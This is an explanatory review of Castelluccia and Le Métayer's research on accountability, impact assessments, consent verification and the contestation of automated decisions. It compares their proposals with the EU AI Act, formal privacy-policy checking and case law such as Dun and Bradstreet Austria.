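The study's central argument starts from the fact that most people cannot read source code, and even experts often struggle to predict from it what a program will do. Publishing the code therefore gives little direct help to someone harmed by a decision. However, one competent reader can act on behalf of thousands of people. Castelluccia and Le Métayer accept this and see transparency mainly as a tool for auditors, regulators and campaign groups. Lack of access is often the obstacle. In the Loomis case,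 the Wisconsin Supreme Court found no breach of due process even though the provider of COMPAS had refused to reveal how the program weighted its inputs.

Castelluccia and Le Métayer then argue that explanations can expose faults but do not guarantee that a system is safe or fair. In the loan example, the bank could truthfully tell every wrongly refused applicant in group A which factors counted against them, and none would learn that their group's false positive rate was four times as high. Citing the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, they add that a right to an explanation leaves individuals to fight their own cases, which takes time, persistence and some technical knowledge.

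Castelluccia and Le Métayer conclude from this that accountability matters most for protecting individuals. Providers and operators should have to show that their systems meet the requirements, through impact assessments, audits and certification, and sanctions should be large enough to make them careful.

The authors admit that accountability gives no absolute guarantee either, so explanation's lack of one is no reason to rank accountability above it. A better reason is that the operator has the data, money and staff to look for faults, and the threat of sanctions gives it a motive. As the authors note, accountability works only if audits are rigorous and regular and the sanctions are serious. Their evidence that it would work consists largely of analogies with other fields, such as the certification of medical devices, and they cite no measured effect on decision systems.

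Castelluccia and Le Métayer rank transparency below accountability, but accountability also depends on it. In Le Métayer's earlier work on logs, the organisation under examination kept the evidence, which was a weakness. The 2019 study addresses this by proposing that supervisors have the power to inspect source code and training data.

A harder problem is that an operator can prove compliance only once someone has chosen a standard. The bank in the example would pass an audit for equalised predictive values but fail one for equalised odds, and it can choose the first until a public authority decides which applies.

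### Five groups of options

Castelluccia and Le Métayer offer mostly procedural options, because they think that public debate, and not an expert group, should settle the substance:

1. Develop and spread knowledge. Researchers should have confidential access to data held by companies, and the law should clearly allow them to reverse-engineer systems to look for bias.
2. Hold a public debate that includes the question of whether a given use is legitimate at all.
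3. Adapt legislation where necessary. Ethics committees should lead discussion, while separate bodies for each sector certify systems, monitor them and impose sanctions.
4. Develop tools that help designers build accountable systems, third parties test them and users question them.
5. Validate and monitor systems. Nobody should deploy an ADS without an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) unless it clearly has no significant effect on people's lives, and certification should be mandatory in some sectors.

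An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) begins with whether the system's purpose, technique and criteria are legitimate. One example is whether it is acceptable to judge a loan application by the applicant's friends on a social network. The assessment then covers the system's qualities, such as accuracy and fairness, and how the system fits in with the people who use it or are affected by its decisions. Operators must justify keeping anything secret. The assessment should also consider the risks of not using the system, since human decisions can be biased too.

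Castelluccia and Le Métayer credit the idea of algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs) to a 2018 report by the AI Now Institute, a US research group, which proposed them for public agencies. They extend most of the report's recommendations to sensitive private systems. They also want AIAs to include outside review and publication, which data protection impact assessments under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lack.

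The third option includes a warning against "hasty legislation". New rules should wait until experts understand the problem, the public has debated it and existing law has proved insufficient. This is sensible for a fast-moving technology, but it conflicts with the fifth option because a compulsory AIA requires a law. People also remain subject to unassessed systems while the debate goes on.

In the Parliament's companion study, *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2019), Ansgar Koene of the University of Nottingham and colleagues are less reluctant to regulate than Castelluccia and Le Métayer. They treat fairness as a question of social justice and conclude that market pressure mostly fails to produce accountability. Their four options are public awareness, including support for watchdogs and whistleblowers; accountability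 in the public sector; regulation and legal liability in the private sector; and global coordination. They consider strict liability, under which a company pays for harm without proof of fault, at a level that could depend on how transparent and how critical the system is. This would give companies a financial reason to be open even without an audit. Castelluccia and Le Métayer go into more detail on what an assessor should examine, but less on who is liable when an assessment misses something.

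### The assessment method applied to facial recognition

Although the study left the detailed design of an AIA to others, Castelluccia and Le Métayer (2020) took up part of that task themselves in *Position Paper*, with a four-step method for assessing facial recognition. The longer version, *Impact Analysis of Facial Recognition*, illustrates the method with an imaginary system for preventing terrorist attacks on trains. A gate photographs each traveller and opens only if the face matches a photograph linked to a valid ticket and does not appear in a police database.

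The analysis starts with the purpose, preventing attacks, which few people would oppose. It then considers the means, checking tickets and identities at the platform. Even if every check worked perfectly, an attacker might hold a valid ticket, be unknown to the police or work for the railway. X-raying luggage might be more effective and would let people travel anonymously, though boarding would take longer. The analysis can stop here, without considering the cameras' accuracy. The objection would not apply to a system that admits a few employees to a restricted area.

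If the means is acceptable, the next step is to assess facial recognition as if it made no errors and its databases were secure. This isolates the objections that better technology would not remove, such as the risk that the checks spread from trains to metros, cinemas and shopping centres. It also allows a comparison with simpler tools. The French data protection authority, CNIL, for example, objected to facial recognition at the entrances of two high schools because a badge would do the same job.

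The last step examines the actual product. ALICEM, a French government app for creating a digital identity, compared a passport photograph with a video the user had just taken. In experiments, recognition systems accepted faked videos more than 84% of the time, so someone with a stolen passport might have been able to create an identity in the victim's name. The app also sent the video to a server, although the phone could probably have made the comparison itself.

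At every step, participants should state whether a claim has evidence behind it, could be tested but has not been, or is a political position. In 2020 Castelluccia and Le Métayer classed the benefits of facial recognition for policing as testable but untested.

The method is good at showing where people disagree, but it does not provide a way to decide. Castelluccia and Le Métayer suggest a table of the effects on each group's well-being, autonomy and fair treatment, and leave the likelihood and severity of these effects for the people affected to discuss. Because the train system is imaginary, the example cannot show whether a railway or a ministry would accept an unfavourable result.

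### Comparison with the EU AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Several of its provisions resemble the 2019 options, but the record does not show that the study influenced them, and the idea of an AIA was already in circulation. The main provisions of the Act as adopted compare with the study as follows:

| | Castelluccia and Le Métayer | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | For any ADS, public or private, that may significantly affect people, with outside review and publication | For high-risk systems used by public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that score credit or price life and health insurance; no outside review before use |
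| Proof of quality | Certification by independent third parties, mandatory in sectors such as justice and healthcare | Conformity assessment of every high-risk system before it goes on the market, often by the provider itself |
| Oversight | Sectoral bodies that can inspect code and data and impose sanctions | National market surveillance authorities and the European Commission's AI Office, with power to impose fines |

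The Act follows the principle that providers should prove their systems meet the requirements, but it often lets them assess compliance themselves. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and products that already need independent certification, such as many medical devices. For most other high-risk uses, including recruitment and education, the provider does the assessment, and the authorities may examine it later.

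The duty to assess impacts is also narrower under the Act than in the 2019 proposal. A private company that uses software to rank job applicants would need an AIA under the proposal. Under the Act, the software is high-risk and its provider must assess its conformity, but the employer does not have to assess its effect on fundamental rights. The Act largely settles legitimacy in advance by prohibiting certain practices, including social scoring, which the facial recognition paper also uses as an example of a questionable purpose.

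Many of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, with effect from 27 July 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The third section contains the fundamental rights impact assessment and the provider's duty to have a system's conformity assessed.

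Other parts of the AI Act are already in force. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the amendment left in place the original prohibitions and the duties for general-purpose models, among other rules. Two further prohibitions start on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The amendment also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes.

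Legislators postponed the high-risk duties so that technical standards and support measures would be ready first. The delay partly supports the warning against hasty legislation, since the EU had set deadlines before the tools for meeting them existed. It also shows the drawback of waiting, because more than eight years will have passed between the study's call for compulsory impact assessments and the first date on which the Act requires one.

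## Consent and the contestation of algorithmic decisions

Impact assessments rely on organisations and regulators to act. Le Métayer worked on how the people concerned can also act for themselves, by refusing consent before a system uses their data or by challenging a decision afterwards.

### Whether people can control their data

In 2012 the European Commission promoted its planned data protection reform with a brochure called "Take control of your personal data". In *The control over personal data* (2015), Christophe Lazaro, then at the University of Namur, and Le Métayer examined what such control means. They found that EU documents mostly present it as a set of "micro-rights", such as the rights to be informed, to withdraw consent and to have data deleted. These rights assume a rational person who weighs each disclosure and then acts.

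One doubt is that people could exercise every right over the data they handed over and still have no say in their profiles. Organisations build these profiles partly from data that the law does not count as personal, and they infer traits that nobody disclosed.

The other reason for doubt is that nobody has time to follow their data through every database, and most people keep the default settings. People who publish information themselves may also wrongly feel that they control who sees it.

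Technology gives people only limited control over their personal data. They can enforce a few choices on their own devices, such as deleting cookies, but once a company holds their data, they have to trust that company. Lazaro and Le Métayer observe that lawyers tend to speak of control precisely when, from a technical standpoint, the person has given it up or shares it.

They wanted to preserve control by supporting it collectively, through independent audits, websites where users jointly rate terms of service, and designs like the private smart meter, which protects customers without any action on their part. Without such support, they concluded, control would be "nothing more than a fairy tale". In the report, they reviewed other people's research and wrote little about how to organise this support. Their criticism also applies to Le Métayer's own earlier work, which includes a 2009 paper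 with Shara Monteleone, listed in dblp, on automating consent through software agents.

### Showing people the risks of a policy

Le Métayer returned to automated consent with the computer scientist Raúl Pardo in *Analysis of Privacy Policies to Enhance Informed Consent (Extended Version)* (2019). People usually consent in a hurry, without reading the terms, so Pardo and Le Métayer propose that they write their own privacy policy in advance, perhaps with expert help, and let software compare it with each company's.

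Le Métayer helped design PILOT, a language for privacy policies. A PILOT policy specifies a type of data, who may collect it and under what conditions, the permitted purposes, a deletion date and any permitted transfers. Because each part has a precise meaning, a program can check whether a company's policy allows only what a person's own policy allows.

Their example is a car park company, Parket, whose cameras read number plates. Parket can bill drivers without asking for consent, but needs consent to send them commercial offers. Alice, a driver, wants the offers and is deciding whether to let Parket share her number plate with its sister company, ParketWW. She assumes that ParketWW may pass data to a car insurer against her wishes, and that the insurer would like to use it for profiling.

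A model checker, a program that searches all the possible states of a model, then looks for any sequence of events that leads to a given harm. Under Alice's assumptions, it gives these answers:

| Question | Alice allows sharing | Alice forbids sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Can ParketWW receive her number plate? | Yes | No |
| Can the insurer receive it? | Yes | No |
| Can the insurer use it for profiling? | Yes | No |

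When the answer is yes, the checker also returns the sequence of events, which here includes ParketWW's breach. Alice can accept the offers and forbid the sharing.

The answers depend on the assumptions. Those in the right-hand column are based on the assumption that Parket itself is honest. If Parket might also leak data to the insurer, forbidding the transfer to ParketWW would no longer protect Alice. Pardo and Le Métayer suggest that campaign groups could supply the assumptions, based on companies' past misconduct. The tool does not estimate how likely a breach is, or what the insurer could infer by combining the number plate with other data. It partly answers the 2015 criticism, because it saves time and reveals a consequence that Alice might have missed, but it gives her no power over profiles that companies build from other sources.

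### A cookie banner, from requirement to check

A precise policy is useless if the software doesn't follow it. In *Model-Checking the Implementation of Consent*, Pardo and Le Métayer (2024) therefore set out to verify the design of consent management systems. One of their examples is flights.com, a flight search site whose operator wants to use cookies for special offers and share the cookies with hotels.com for advertising.

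The GDPR requires consent to be informed. Pardo and Le Métayer translate part of this requirement into a condition that a machine can check: before a company receives an item of data, the person it comes from must have received the company's policy for that type of data. They also require the policy attached to the data to stay within the limits of the person's own policy.

In this example, Alice lets flights.com use cookies for special offers until 21 December 2024 but allows no sharing. The design works as follows:

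1. The site's server sends Alice's browser a request together with its policy.
2. The browser compares the two policies. If the site wants to share cookies with hotels.com, the browser sends nothing and waits for another request.
3. If the site asks only for special offers until the same date, the browser sends the cookie with that policy attached.
4. If hotels.com later asks for the cookie, the server finds no permission to share it and refuses.

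Pardo and Le Métayer describe the browser and the server as state machines in TLA+, a specification language. They first check that a set of abstract rules for exchanging data satisfies both conditions. They then check that the browser and server design never does anything these rules forbid, so it satisfies the conditions too. Because the check has two stages, developers can prove a new requirement once, for the simpler abstract rules, and it will hold for every design that follows them.

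The check takes less than ten seconds, but the model has only one person, one item of data, two companies and three policies. Adding more makes the number of states grow too fast. Pardo and Le Métayer conjecture that larger systems would give the same result, partly because consent for one item does not affect consent for another. This is plausible, but they leave the proof for later. *Anumati* (2026), which applies the same kind of check to consent between AI agents, has the same limitation. It covers three changes of policy version and two changes in an agent's capabilities, and acknowledges that this proves nothing about larger numbers.

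As with the smart meter, the proof covers the design, not the finished code. The model includes requests, collection and transfers, but not what a company does with the data afterwards. If flights.com followed every step and then used the cookie for profiling, the check would not reveal it.

A second example, a shopping centre that tracks phones by Bluetooth, depends even more on trust. Phones broadcast their addresses to every receiver in range, and the design relies on each receiver to discard the addresses it has no permission to keep.

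The largest gap is that the formal condition does not establish whether a person understood the policy or was free to refuse. Alice counts as informed once her browser has received the policy, even if she has not read it. An employee afraid to refuse an employer's request could go through the same steps as Alice. In their 2019 report, Pardo and Le Métayer accept that a formal definition cannot capture an imbalance of power or determine whether a stated purpose is specific enough, and that people have to judge both.

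### Challenging a refusal

Consent offers little help to someone who is refused a loan, because the applicant wanted a decision but objects to the outcome. Le Métayer studied such disputes with Clément Henin, a French civil servant whose Inria doctorate he and Castelluccia supervised. Henin lists the French system for allocating donor hearts as one application of this research.

Unlike the 2019 study, Henin and Le Métayer's *A framework to contest and justify algorithmic decisions* (2021) and *Beyond explainability* (2022) separate explanation from justification. An explanation helps someone understand how a system reached a result, while a justification is meant to convince them that the result is right. A justification therefore needs a norm independent of the system and evidence that the norm supports the decision in this case. Someone who contests a decision also needs an independent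 norm, with evidence that it counts against the decision.

For instance, a bank might say it refused a loan because the applicant's score was below 600. This explains the refusal but does not justify it, because the threshold is part of the system in dispute.

In a hypothetical challenge, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns €2,400 a month and explains that existing debts counted most against the application. The applicant contests the refusal by invoking a norm, the bank's published promise to lend when total repayments stay below a third of income. The applicant supplies payslips and loan contracts as evidence that repayments, including the new loan, would total €600 a month, or a quarter of income.

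The bank now has to answer the argument rather than repeat the score. It could dispute the evidence by documenting another debt that raises repayments to €900, or 37.5% of income. Or it could accept the figures but invoke a different norm, such as a 5% limit on expected defaults, and show that 12% of similar borrowers default. The applicant could then ask why this norm should override the published promise. If the bank cannot answer adequately, it has no justification for the refusal.

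Henin and Le Métayer built a prototype of their framework and applied it to a credit decision system, showing that software can support this kind of exchange. Whether refused applicants would fare better with it depends on their circumstances as well as the software.

Other researchers reach similar conclusions about explanations. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that contestability depends more on understanding why a decision is correct than on seeing how an algorithm works. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, likewise argue for telling people the rationale behind a system. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, apply the distinction to French university admissions. Alfrink and colleagues, who count the 2021 framework among the early work on contestable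 AI, want people to be able to intervene while a system is being designed. This would help when the system's purpose is at fault, because challenging one refusal may not change that purpose.

### Who chooses the norms

In the loan example, both norms come from the bank, which could write rules it will always satisfy. An applicant could cite an outside norm, such as discrimination law, but the two sides may then disagree about which norm matters. The procedure makes this disagreement clear but cannot settle it. In the earlier example of two groups of borrowers, the bank's system met one standard of fairness and failed another, so the bank and a wrongly refused applicant could both have sound evidence.

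Reuben Binns, whose definition of accountability the 2019 study adopted, addresses this problem in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*. He argues that people should not have to accept decisions based on standards they could reasonably reject, so an operator must appeal to standards that people with different values can share. He calls this a partial answer, and it is least helpful when both standards are reasonable, as in the borrowing example.

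*Transparency as design publicity* (2020) requires less of operators, who should declare the norms they have chosen, even if their reasons are not fully persuasive, so that the public can debate and revise them. But a system that can be justified to the public can still fail individuals. The bank may be able to justify a system whose warnings are right 80% of the time, but that does little for a reliable borrower flagged by one of the 20% that are wrong.

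The operator's evidence is also open to doubt. In the loan example, the 12% default rate comes from the bank's own records, and the bank decides which borrowers count as similar. The applicant can't check either. Le Métayer and Sonia Desmoulin-Canselier had proposed a partial remedy in 2018, in *Algorithmic Decision Systems in the Health and Justice Sectors*. The paper presents certification as a complement to explanation, because it delegates some of the checking to a certifier. A certifier could examine the default rates of thousands of borrowers, which no applicant can do, but could not tell whether the bank had misread one applicant's payslip, so individuals would still need a way to object.

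### Contesting decisions in law and in practice

The GDPR gives people a right to contest certain decisions made solely by automated means, but sets no procedure for doing so. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice clarified in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) what people may learn before contesting a decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

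The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula does not meet this requirement, but an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result may. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on each side. This limited disclosure resembles the 2019 study's idea of transparency towards chosen parties.

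The Court connected this right with the right to contest, and an explanation can help someone contest a decision, for instance by exposing an error in the data. In Henin and Le Métayer's terms, however, it is still an explanation rather than a justification. A customer who learns that a longer stay at one address would have secured the contract knows how to get a different answer next time, but the ruling on access does not require the company to show that length of residence is a good reason to refuse anyone.

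Access to evidence seems to matter a great deal, though it did not guarantee success. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) examines 168 legal cases and finds that only 1 of the 11 in which people lacked it ended in their favour. Eleven cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and disputes that become legal cases may not be typical.

Canada's visa system shows that a published assessment may do little to help the people affected. The immigration department uses an algorithm to sort temporary visa applications by risk. It has published an outside review and an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire whose weighted answers place a system in one of four impact levels. In *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), Das, Ahmed and colleagues compared these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit.

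The documents emphasise transparency and procedural safeguards, but applicants did not know how officials judged their cases and tried to work out the criteria by comparing results. Das and colleagues also found that applicants' experiences depended on their position in the international visa system, although the documents describe a uniform procedure. The assessment did not capture the harm people suffered from long, uncertain waits. Reddit users are not a representative sample, and their theories about the system may be wrong. Still, applicants who have to guess the criteria cannot easily argue that an official misapplied them.

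Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, which describes fieldwork on public services in India and the United States, reports that people needed an explanation to contest a decision but often could not act on it. Some lacked access to legal knowledge, and others were afraid to complain. An advocate who can bring the challenge may help them more than a fuller explanation.
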